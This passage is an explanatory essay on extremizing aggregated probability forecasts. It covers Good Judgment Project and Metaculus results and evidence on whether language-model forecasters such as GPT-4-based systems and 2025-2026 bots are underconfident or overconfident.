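Some practitioners, including developers of language-model forecasters, instead multiply log odds by √3, which moves forecasts away from 50%. The theorem does not cover this, because its correction requires a known prior, which may be far from 50%, and moves the average linearly away from that prior. Neyman and Roughgarden mention other methods for extremizing probabilities only to say that they are "not our setting". Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), also describes the correction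 as a move away from the prior.

The two versions give similar results when the prior is 50% and the average is close to it. Both turn an average of 60% into 67%. But an average of 90% becomes 98% if √3 multiplies the log odds, and 119% under the linear rule. Capping that at 100% would preserve the guarantee, since it can only reduce the squared error, but it would mean claiming certainty. Working in log odds keeps the forecast below 100%, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

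### Why the prior matters

With a prior far from 50%, the two versions can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, and two forecasters with conditionally independent evidence both say 20%. The prior odds are 1/9 and each forecaster's odds are 1/4, so each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 9/4. The combined odds are

1/9 × 9/4 × 9/4 = 9/16,

which is a probability of 36%. Both forecasters found a reason to raise the estimate, and their reasons were different, so someone who knows both reasons should raise it further. Multiplying log odds by √3 around 50% instead gives 8%, which is lower than the probability before anyone had looked at the evidence.

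| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average, with no correction | 20% |
| Log odds multiplied by √3, away from 50% | 8% |
| Distance from the prior multiplied by 1.29, the value of d for two forecasters | 23% |
| Distance from the prior multiplied by √3 | 27% |
| Exact answer for independent evidence | 36% |

If the true chance is 36%, reporting 20% adds an expected 0.026 to the Brier score compared with reporting 36%, and reporting 8% adds 0.077, so the correction from 20% to 8% triples the loss. The correction also does harm if the forecasters share all their evidence, because 20% is then the right answer. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule gives a figure well below 36% because it also has to guard against that case.

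According to Lichtendahl and colleagues, earlier extremizing methods either assume a prior of 50% or leave the prior out. Their example of the problem is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from 10%. A method that measures extremeness from 50% treats the 30% forecast as more extreme.

The two versions conflict only when the average lies between the prior and 50%. A correction around 50% can therefore still improve a crowd's overall score when the base rate is low, as long as enough of the crowd's averages lie outside that range.

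Choosing the prior is harder for a political question than for rain, since there may be no agreed set of past cases. Even a well-measured base rate may be the wrong reference point, because the rule for shared evidence counts only once everything that all the forecasters know. A poll that everyone has read therefore belongs with the base rate.

Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which way to move their average. Suppose again that two forecasters both say 20%, but this time their shared knowledge puts the event at 30%. Each then has private evidence against it, and the combined forecast should fall to 13%. If their shared knowledge puts it at 10%, each has private evidence for it, and the combined forecast should rise to 36%.

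### When the correction should run the other way

Lichtendahl and colleagues, like Powell and colleagues, define extremizing as moving the average away from the prior. Raising 20% to 36% in the earlier example therefore counts as extremizing, even though it moves the forecast closer to 50%. Any other change to the average is antiextremizing, which usually means moving it back toward the prior.

They explain that extremizing is usually right because each forecast gives some weight to the prior, so averaging two forecasts counts the prior twice and pulls the result too close to it. Averaging also counts shared evidence twice, which pushes the result away from the prior when that evidence points away from it.

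A numerical example in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* produces antiextremizing with only two experts. They forecast whether a borrower will default, and they start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Someone who has seen d defaults among k similar borrowers should therefore give the next one a (d + 1)/(k + 2) probability of default. Each expert has seen two borrowers, one of whom the other expert has also seen.

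The first expert has seen two defaults and says 75%. The second has seen one default and says 50%. Both of the first expert's borrowers defaulted, so the borrower the experts share must have defaulted. Together they have seen three borrowers and two defaults, which gives 3/5, or 60%. Their average of 62.5% is too high because it counts the shared default twice, so the right correction is slightly inward, toward the prior of 50%.

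If the experts had seen four different borrowers, three of whom defaulted, the right answer would have been 67%, and extremizing would have been correct. It would also have been correct if each expert had seen two defaults, with one borrower in common. Their average would then have been 75%, while three defaults out of three gives 80%. So sharing some evidence does not by itself reverse the direction of the correction.

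Across several versions of their model, Lichtendahl and colleagues find that as forecasters share more of their evidence, the average should be extremized less, and the range of forecasts that should be antiextremized grows. They tested a related method by combining machine-learning forecasts of mortgage defaults and defective used cars, where the base rates were far from 50%. It was more accurate than existing methods. The method includes the prior and estimates its weights from past outcomes, so it can push the average outward or inward depending on the data.

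Overconfidence among forecasters is another reason to move the average inward. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, the partial-information model and the guarantee behind √3 all assume that each forecaster is calibrated, which the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey are not. Lichtendahl and colleagues address this by recalibrating each person's forecasts before combining them. Without that step, the inward correction for overconfidence may partly or wholly cancel the outward correction for separate evidence, and the net direction depends on which is larger.

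### Correcting a single question

For a one-off question, there may be no past record for fitting an extremizing factor or recalibrating individual forecasters. Satopää's *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* (2021) describes a Bayesian method that requires only the forecasts on that question. It extends the idea of partial information by allowing for disagreement due to noise in the forecasts as well as differences in evidence.

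Disagreement among calibrated forecasters is a sign that they have separate evidence, which justifies pushing their average out further. If the disagreement is noise, pushing the average out that far would mean treating random errors as information.

Calibrated forecasters can't disagree widely very often. If one gives an event 5% or less and another gives it 95% or more, one of them must be wrong. Each is wrong on at most 5% of forecasts that extreme, so they can disagree this widely on at most one question in ten. Wide disagreement on a single question makes noise a more likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that either forecaster is miscalibrated.

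Satopää's method formalizes this reasoning. It compares the spread of the forecasts with the spread that differences in evidence could plausibly produce, and treats the excess as noise. It does this separately for each question, so no single factor has to suit them all. On forecasts from a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, its Brier score was about 20% better than the simple average's and 10% to 25% better than those of other common methods. Almost all of the advantage came from better calibration.

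Bayesian methods that work from a single question still need assumptions about how forecasters' evidence typically overlaps. These assumptions matter most when everyone agrees. If ten people all say 60%, their forecasts have no spread to analyse, and the partial-information model allows a combined forecast anywhere from 60% to near certainty.

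## Has extremizing improved human forecasts in practice?

Forecasting tournaments can provide enough forecasts with known outcomes to estimate a correction and then test it. The best-known record comes from the Good Judgment Project. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored tournaments in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, and the project won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

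### The winning recipe

In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time, and IARPA averaged the Brier scores over days as well as questions. On any given day, the project had a mixture of new and old forecasts from people of very different ability. Its algorithm gave more weight to forecasters who had better records or had put more effort into their answers, and less weight to older forecasts. It then averaged the log odds and multiplied the result by an extremizing factor, which was estimated from data and could be below 1.

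The first-year version, described by Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) in *The Good Judgment Project*, took a weighted average of the probabilities themselves and then extremized it by a factor between 3 and 4. A factor of 3 turns an average of 70% into 93%, and a factor of 4 turns it into 97%. Forecasts lost weight exponentially as they aged, so a two-day-old forecast counted roughly a third as much as a new one. Extremizing helped most, followed by giving old forecasts less weight, and then by weighting people by their scores on tests of intelligence, personality and knowledge.

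*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the algorithm with a 35% improvement over an unweighted average. The project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. But the control group worked alone and without training, so the 60% includes the benefits of training and teamwork. Even the 35% improvement comes from weighting and discounting as well as extremizing.

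Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, ran experiments on training and teamwork and left the algorithm's results to other papers. They found that individual volunteers were somewhat overconfident, with or without training. When volunteers claimed certainty during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. The average of their forecasts could still be underconfident, as in the earlier example of overconfident judges.

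### How much the extremizing step added

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, reduced the recipe to a one-parameter formula that averages the experts' log odds and multiplies the average by a constant. The method is right if each expert's log odds are the true log odds shrunk toward zero by the same proportion, plus random error. For example, if everyone's log odds are half as large as they should be, averaging removes the random error and multiplying by 2 undoes the shrinkage.

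Because the formula has only one number to estimate, it has little room to overfit (fit accidents in past data that won't recur). It beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. But 69 events are too few to estimate the best factor very precisely. Sevilla (2021) notes in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* that the experiment's confidence interval includes √3, the limit of Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical factor.

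An extremizing factor that suits averaged log odds may not suit averaged probabilities, because random error has already pulled those toward 50%. The order of the steps can matter too. Ungar and colleagues found that extremizing each forecast before averaging worked poorly, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds. Turner and colleagues (2014) had more success with that order in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*. The best of their simpler models recalibrated each person's forecasts and then averaged them in log odds, which improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions. When researchers average log odds, multiplying before or after averaging gives the same answer if all the log odds are finite and get the same factor. The answers can differ if researchers average probabilities instead or estimate the factor in a different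 way.

Powell and colleagues measured the effect of extremizing on 462 of the project's questions, which averaged about 500 forecasters each. About 20% of the events happened, so someone who always said 20% would have scored about 0.16. The plain average of the probabilities scored 0.098, and extremizing it cut the score to 0.061. The extremized average was more accurate on about 85% of the questions.

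The fitted factor was about 3.4, which by itself turns 70% into 95%, though the formula also added a constant. Powell and colleagues guarded against hindsight by dividing the questions into ten groups. They estimated the constants from nine groups, scored the formula on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing.

Powell and colleagues found a similar factor, about 4, for 500 general-knowledge statements that roughly 100 people each had judged. The added constant mattered more here, because half the statements were true but the average forecast was above 50% for about three-quarters of all 500. A factor alone would have pushed many of the forecasts for false statements further in the wrong direction. They suggest that the false statements sounded plausible because they were true statements with a subtle change.

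### Using the shape of disagreement

An average forecast of 30% might come from a crowd in which everyone says about 30%, or from one in which six people in seven say 20% and the seventh says 90%. Multiplying the average's log odds by 3.4 lowers it to about 5% in both cases, although the dissenters in the second crowd may know something that the majority does not.

Powell and colleagues adjust for such minorities using skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of forecasts is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing gives a few distant forecasts a large influence and preserves their direction, so a small group far above the rest makes the skewness positive. Forecasts near 0% or 100% are lopsided anyway because the scale ends there. The method therefore subtracts the skewness of a standard bell-like or U-shaped curve on the same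 scale, a beta distribution, with the same mean and spread. The combined forecast is then

log odds = a + b × (log odds of the mean) + c × (excess skewness)^(1/3).

All three constants come from past questions. In the project's data c was positive, meaning that contrarian minorities had tended to be right, and the adjustment cut the Brier score from 0.061 to 0.046. The forecast was on the right side of 50% for 95% of questions, up from 91%. On the general-knowledge statements the score fell less, from 0.107 to 0.098.

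The factor b rose from 3.4 to 4.8 once the formula included skewness. Stronger extremizing is justified when a crowd has no informed dissenters, and the skewness term can weaken or even reverse the extremizing when there are some. Multiplying log odds can never move a forecast across 50%, so it cannot correct a crowd whose majority is wrong. Powell and colleagues conjecture that decisive evidence is often "lumpy", meaning that a few people have it and most have none.

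### Bias, noise and information

You can't tell from a better score which fault a method has corrected. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) divided the causes of error in the project's forecasts into bias, noise and missing information. They arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which made bias a systematic tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that tracks it.

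For untrained volunteers forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and discarded information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net gain of 0.05. Adding more people didn't remove the pull toward 50%. Averaging probits, which behave much like log odds, avoided most of the 0.02 loss.

Satopää and colleagues then rebuilt the tournament recipe from separate parts, including a recalibration step that multiplies the average probit by one constant and adds another. This step extremizes if the multiplier is above 1. They estimated the constants for each question from all the other questions. In the full recipe, discounting old forecasts and weighting forecasters each accounted for about half of the noise reduction. Recalibration produced essentially all of the bias reduction and most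 of the information gain. An average with recalibration alone was about as accurate as the full recipe.

The gain in information is consistent with the rule that extremizing cannot improve resolution, because resolution doesn't depend on the probability assigned to each group of events. Information in this model is the covariance between the signal behind a forecast and the forces that determine the outcome, so it does depend on those probabilities and increases when forecasts that already point the right way move further apart.

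Extremizing probably reduced bias simply because most events in the tournament did not happen. Most averages were therefore below 50%, and pushing them away from 50% moved them down toward the low base rate. If volunteers overestimated the chance of change, extremizing would correct that error even without separate evidence to combine. An extremizing factor fitted to these questions could therefore be too large for questions where change is more common.

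The benefits also depended on how soon the answer would be known. Recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made closer to 60 days before the outcome, the longest horizon studied. Satopää and colleagues suggest that it treated irrelevant variation as information. They expect forecasters to be about equally ignorant of distant events and to acquire different evidence as news comes out, which would leave more scattered evidence to combine shortly before a question closes.

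### Why teams and superforecasters need less

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others in teams, where they shared articles and explained their reasoning. In the second year, it put 60 of the best performers from the first year into five teams of superforecasters. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* cites Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 finding that extremizing does little for teams that share information well, as these did.

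Ungar and colleagues explain the difference by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is irreducible when nobody in the group has the evidence to settle the question, and personal when someone in the group knows more than the forecaster. Exchange rates involve little personal uncertainty, since an expert can hardly do better than an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. A rigged election in an obscure country involves a lot, since a few people may already know the result. Extremizing can compensate only for how far people moderate their forecasts because of personal uncertainty.

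A team can remove that allowance by sharing evidence before anyone averages its forecasts. In the partial-information model, suppose ten people each have a tenth of the relevant evidence, and each pair has 30% of their evidence in common. If all ten say 70%, the right combined forecast is 94%. If they first tell one another everything they know, each will say 94%, and extremizing the average would make it too confident.

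In 2023, Satopää and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by assembling crowds of ten with different proportions of teammates and people who worked alone. They combined each crowd's forecasts using Satopää's Bayesian method for one-off questions, which usually extremizes the average in large crowds. When nearly everyone came from the same team, the method did worse than a plain average of probits. The teammates' remaining disagreements were mostly noise, but the method still treated some of them as signs of separate evidence.

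For superforecasters, the differences among methods of combining forecasts that need no past data were small and not statistically significant. Methods fitted to past outcomes beat a simple average only when the answer was close. Superforecasters may already have most of the useful public evidence, which would leave little for a formula to recover. The project adjusted the amount of extremizing to the diversity and sophistication of the group.

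Team forecasts can still benefit from correction. In the first year, prediction markets beat the unadjusted average of the ordinary teams' forecasts, but weighting, discounting and extremizing those forecasts produced the best results.

### Hindsight, large errors and later data

Critics of extremizing object that researchers often choose the factor after seeing the outcomes. Cross-validation, which tests a formula on questions left out of the fitting, largely answers this objection for the tournament. Powell and colleagues used it, as did the study of bias, noise and information. However, the questions left out came from the same tournament as those used for fitting, and sometimes from the same months. These tests support using the factor on similar questions with a similar crowd, but they can't show that it will suit a crowd five years later.

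The extremizing parameter can also make a wrong forecast much worse. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone between September and the end of December 2011. The project's best forecasters started at about 20% and went lower over the following weeks. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that trained teams averaged 1.44 on Brier's original scale, or 0.72 on the modern one, which is about what a constant forecast of 15% would score. Extremizing by a factor of 3 would have turned that 15% into 0.5% and worsened the score to 0.99.

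Powell and colleagues found the same trade-off across their whole set: the more accurate methods tended to make more extreme errors. The average scores already include these errors, and extremizing still scored much better. A user who cares more about avoiding a single disastrous error than about the average score might prefer a smaller extremizing factor.

An anonymous expert interviewed about the project said more recent data suggested that its success with extremizing had been a fluke, but the account includes no figures to support this. An advantage on 85% of 462 questions is hard to attribute to luck, though extremizing can improve one crowd's forecasts without improving another's.

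### The Metaculus test

Sevilla compared methods outside the tournament, using 899 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He applied Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical factor, rather than a fitted one, to averaged log odds, although their theorem does not cover this use. He tried each method with and without giving more weight to recent forecasts.

| Method | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights |
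|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Mean of log odds, factor fitted in hindsight (1.55 and 1.50) | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Mean of log odds, theoretical factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Mean of log odds, theoretical factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

The theoretical factor matched the one fitted in hindsight, so the improvement did not depend on searching for a favourable number. But the improvement was much smaller than in the tournament. Extremizing cut the score of the averaged log odds by about 4%, from 0.116 to 0.111, while weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the score about three times as much. Even when Sevilla extremized the mean of the probabilities, as Powell and colleagues had done, the score improved by only about 8%, compared with 38% in the tournament data. Metaculus's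 own forecast, available for 774 of the questions, also scored 0.111.

The method in the last row of the table moves forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved as "yes". It therefore raises an average forecast of 40%, which moving away from 50% would lower. Sevilla acknowledges that he knew the 36% only in hindsight. He checked how much the share had varied over time and found weak evidence that it was stable. One commenter replied that 50% is also an arbitrary reference point, and suggested using the crowd's earlier forecast on the same question.

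Neyman, whose theorem had inspired the test, told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data. Neyman also suspected that a crowd whose forecasts vary less needs less extremizing.

Other participants in the online debate doubted that the modest gain would last. Metaculus forecasters had been underconfident before about 2020, and critics argued that the forecasters had since learned to correct this themselves. One critic repeatedly fitted an extremizing factor to the latest 100 questions and applied it to the next ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this did almost the same as the median and the averaged log odds, and only very slightly better. The reply was that a community's confidence should change gradually, so underconfidence on recent questions is a reasonable guide to the next few.

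Under the Brier score, the possible gain and loss from extremizing are equal. Extremizing by a factor of 1.55 turns an average forecast of 70% into 79%. If such events happen 79% of the time, the correction improves the expected score by about 0.008. If the crowd has improved and they happen 70% of the time, the correction worsens it by the same amount. The case for a small correction therefore depends on whether the old underconfidence is more likely than not to persist. A long historical average is not enough to show that it will if the crowd has been changing.

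Critics also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts are public, because people who can see the crowd's forecast may already have taken into account what others know. This may help explain why the gain on Metaculus was so small, although its questions and forecasters also differed from the tournament's.

The objection applies even more strongly to prediction markets. In the project's markets, a contract paid $1 if an event happened, so a price of 60 cents implied a probability of 60%. A trader who thinks the price is too close to 50% can profit by pushing it outward, and other traders can see the new price and respond. Satopää and colleagues studied two such markets from the project's second year. Both reduced noise and bias and increased information, and they improved on individual forecasts more than any other method that needed no past outcomes. The researchers also cite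 earlier work showing that market prices are often well calibrated. Extremizing a market's prices therefore requires evidence that they have been too close to 50%.

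## Are language models underconfident forecasters?

Extremizing a language model's forecasts also requires evidence that they have been too close to 50%. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported some of the first such evidence in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, rarely gave low probabilities, and most of its calibration error was underconfidence. Later tests found underconfidence in some models and overconfidence in others, and several leading models of 2025 were close to calibrated.

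### The GPT-4 system

The system searched for news on each question, summarised the most relevant articles and gave the summaries to two versions of GPT-4, one of which the researchers had trained further on forecasting. It collected three forecasts from each version and combined the six with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers. On 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the platforms' crowds. Without news, the best of 14 models scored 0.208, and most scored about 0.25 or worse.

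Halawi and colleagues looked for the system's weaknesses on a separate set of 840 questions, which they had also used to tune it. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system had a Brier score of 0.199, against the crowd's 0.246. On the test questions, this lead was much smaller, 0.238 against 0.240. When the crowd was within 5 points of certainty, the system was 7% more accurate at picking the right side of 50%, but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. Forecasting 20% instead of 3% for an event that does not happen worsens the score by about the same amount.

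The 7% figure is puzzling because a calibrated crowd that claims at least 95% certainty is right at least 95% of the time, so a system could not be right 7% more often. Either the crowd was overconfident on these questions, or the figure compares something else. The system's worse Brier score doesn't depend on this figure. The system may have scored worse either because it was underconfident or because it couldn't tell very unlikely events from fairly unlikely ones.

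The calibration results suggest that underconfidence was only a small part of the problem. Events the system put near 0% happened less often than forecast, and events it put near 100% happened more often, but Halawi and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated. They also tried two standard corrections. Binning replaces each forecast with the frequency of events in its range, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve from forecasts to frequencies. Either should help if forecasts are consistently too close to 50% and there is enough data, but neither improved the system's performance.

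A forecaster can avoid low probabilities and still be calibrated. Suppose a system gives 15% to each of 100 events, and 15 happen. A crowd gives 5% to 80 of those events, of which 4 happen, and 55% to the other 20, of which 11 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the crowd has a Brier score of 0.088 and the system 0.128 (lower is better), because the crowd has more resolution, meaning it better separates likely events from unlikely ones. Doubling the system's log odds would turn its 15% into 3% and worsen its score to 0.142.

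Some of the underconfidence may also have come from the system's design. Averaging six forecasts pulls them toward 50% if they contain random error, just as it does with people. To prevent overconfidence, the researchers had trained the second version of GPT-4 only on forecasts within 15 percentage points of the crowd's. They also instructed the models to check for overconfidence and underconfidence. The results therefore can't show how far GPT-4 would have hedged without these safeguards against extreme forecasts.

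### Bots against professionals

Since 2024 Metaculus has run contests in which forecasting bots answer some of the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters with strong records. Most bots use commercial language models. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* covers the first contest, from July to September 2024. The professionals were willing to forecast below 2% and above 90%, while the median of the nine best bots stayed closer to 50%.

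However, the bots generally overestimated the chance of "yes". Events to which they gave 29% happened only 12% of the time, which by itself looks like underconfidence, but on their five worst questions relative to the professionals, they gave 70% to 75% to events that did not happen. Moving their forecasts away from 50% would have improved the low ones and worsened many of the high ones. Metaculus suggested lowering the forecasts instead, for example from 30% to 20%.

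In the second contest, from October to December 2024, one bot was so far ahead of the others that it made up the bot team alone. Metaculus compared its forecasts with the professionals' median:

| | Best bot | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the lowest fifth of forecasts | 7% | 2% |
| Average of the highest fifth of forecasts | 76% | 87% |
| Average forecast for events that happened, minus the average for events that did not | 26 points | 44 points |

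The bot's forecasts were again closer to 50%, but Metaculus judged both the bot and the professionals to be well calibrated. It attributed the professionals' lead to their greater ability to distinguish events that happened from events that did not. On this reading, the bot's forecasts covered a narrower range because it had less information.

The professionals answered only 122 questions, too few to settle the matter. Each fifth contains about 24, so an observed frequency near 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, and moderate underconfidence could easily go unnoticed. The bot's maker, Phil Godzin, had also tried to make it cautious by telling the language models that they had historically been overconfident, discarding the two most extreme of their eight forecasts and averaging the other six.

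### Calibration in 2025

The largest set of calibration figures for 2025 models comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, giving every model the same news and market prices. The researchers sorted forecasts into bins and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap across bins between the forecast probability and how often the events happened, counting gaps equally whether forecasts were too high or too low.

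| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

The best three models in the table missed the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average. An error that small makes severe hedging unlikely, but the measure gives the same result whether forecasts are too close to 50% or too far from it. The calibration curves show that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated of the 23 models, often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% and was almost always right when it did.

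In a smaller analysis of 100 events, Yang and colleagues looked only at outcomes that happened and found that most models had given them lower probabilities than the market had, a pattern they call conservatism. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market around 50% to 60%, but its forecasts were cautious at the top of the range.

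However, looking only at outcomes that happened makes any less informed forecaster seem underconfident. In the earlier example of events with chances of 80% and 20%, a forecaster who can tell them apart gives an average of 68% to those that happen, while one who always says 50% gives them 50%. This gap reflects a difference in knowledge rather than calibration. A model would also fall below the market if it underestimated the chance of "yes", so a fair test must also include outcomes that did not happen. The market is also a doubtful benchmark, because its calibration error was larger than that of any model in the table.

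*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 and found that most were overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. Lu also tried a narrative prompt, which asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day its outcome becomes known. With this prompt, the Claude models were underconfident. The models received the same news articles with both prompts, so a prompt's wording alone can affect calibration.

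Bot makers have encountered both underconfidence and overconfidence. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two quarterly contests. The gain is sizeable, but Platt scaling can correct underconfidence, overconfidence or a general bias toward "yes", so the gain doesn't show which of these the bots had. Setting a minimum and maximum for forecasts helps only if some of the most extreme ones are wrong. In the autumn 2025 contest, prize-winning bots that set such limits tended to score better than winners that did not (a correlation of 0.48).

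The review suggests that a single misreading or out-of-date article can lead to a near-certain forecast, which scores very badly if it is wrong. Bot makers repeatedly reported that their bots had mistaken open questions for settled ones and answered with near certainty. A bot could therefore be too cautious on ordinary questions and much too confident on the few it had misunderstood. Extremizing all its forecasts by the same factor would make those few errors worse.

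*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small language model trained on past outcomes and human forecasts to adjust the forecasts of larger models. The adjustments generally improved both calibration and how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not. Extremizing can't improve that separation, so these gains are not specifically evidence that the larger models were underconfident.

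### What equal accuracy leaves open

The best-known results from 2026 concern accuracy. Metaculus measures the gap between bots and professionals with a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 times the logarithm of the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average score per question in each contest:

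| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 gap between the bots and the professionals is far too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the narrowing came from numeric questions, on which the bots beat the professionals in spring 2026. Hedging toward 50% applies to yes-or-no questions, on which Metaculus reports an improvement from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026.

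An underconfident forecaster and an overconfident one can get nearly equal logarithmic scores, or equal Brier scores. Suppose each event on a long list has a 90% chance of happening, and the underconfident bots say 85% while the overconfident professionals say 95%. The professionals score 11 points higher on the nine events in ten that happen and 110 points lower on the one that doesn't. On average, the bots score 1 point higher.

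The spring 2026 results had a milder version of this pattern. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could mean that the bots were still giving more moderate forecasts, or that they had much better information on a few questions.

The scores put a rough limit on how much the bots hedged. If events have a 3% chance, a forecaster who says 10% scores on average 3.7 points per question lower than one who says 3%. Bots that hedged this much on every question would need some other advantage over the professionals to finish only 0.26 points behind. The Brier score is less sensitive to this hedge, which worsens it by only 0.005 on average.

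ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares language models with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions.

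Market prices make ForecastBench a weak test of hedging. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters receive the market price from the day the organisers compiled the questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 50 on the benchmark's scale. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 forecasters with enough data to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had received.

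Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the forecasts of one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the correlation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work. A model that repeats well-calibrated prices will produce well-calibrated forecasts, so we can't tell from its record whether it would hedge on a question that has no market.

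### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Language models also have a reputation for overconfidence, which comes largely from factual questions, where they often overstate their confidence that an answer is right. A model can do this and still hedge its forecasts, because a confidence rating measures how likely the model's answer is to be right, not how likely an event is to happen.

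In a factual test, the model chooses the statement that it rates. Suppose it roughly estimates the probability of each of four possible answers and gives the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is more likely than the others to be too high by chance, so the ratings can be overconfident even if the errors cancel out across all four answers. In a forecasting question, the question writer has already chosen the event. Random error can still make a single forecaster overconfident, but there is no added effect from picking the highest of several estimates.

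50% also means different things in the two tasks. For a yes-or-no event, it favors neither outcome. For an open question with hundreds of possible answers, 50% confidence in one of them is a strong claim. If only 30% of such answers are right, the model is overconfident, even though its ratings look cautious. Raising its confidence in an answer from 30% to 50% would add to this overconfidence, whereas raising an event forecast from 30% to 50% makes it noncommittal.

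The two tasks also involve different kinds of uncertainty. The answer to a factual question already exists, so a well-informed model may be justified in giving it 99% confidence. Before a close election, even a well-informed forecaster may have no grounds for more than 60%. A model that does well on one task may do poorly on the other, so benchmarks such as *FOReCAst* (2025) measure confidence on forecasting questions directly. *FOReCAst* found that both prediction and calibration were difficult for models.

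Turning an event forecast into an answer with a confidence rating can hide errors. For example, a forecast of 29% becomes the answer "no" with 71% confidence. In the first Metaculus contest, that answer would have been right 88% of the time. If an equal number of "yes" answers at about 70% confidence were right only half the time, the answers together would be right 69% of the time, and the model would look calibrated despite a strong bias toward "yes".

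The difference between the tasks can't explain Lu's results, because the models Lu tested were giving probabilities of future events. So some language models have been overconfident forecasters.

### How a test can distort the curve

A calibration curve depends on the mix of questions as well as on the forecaster. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to each of 50 sports events, of which 70% happen, and to each of 50 political events, of which 90% happen. Overall, 80% of the events happen, so the curve shows perfect calibration even though the model is overconfident about sports and underconfident about politics. About three-quarters of the Prophet Arena events were sports. Yang and colleagues found that their main results held when they gave the categories more equal weight, but a curve that combines categories can still hide opposite errors.

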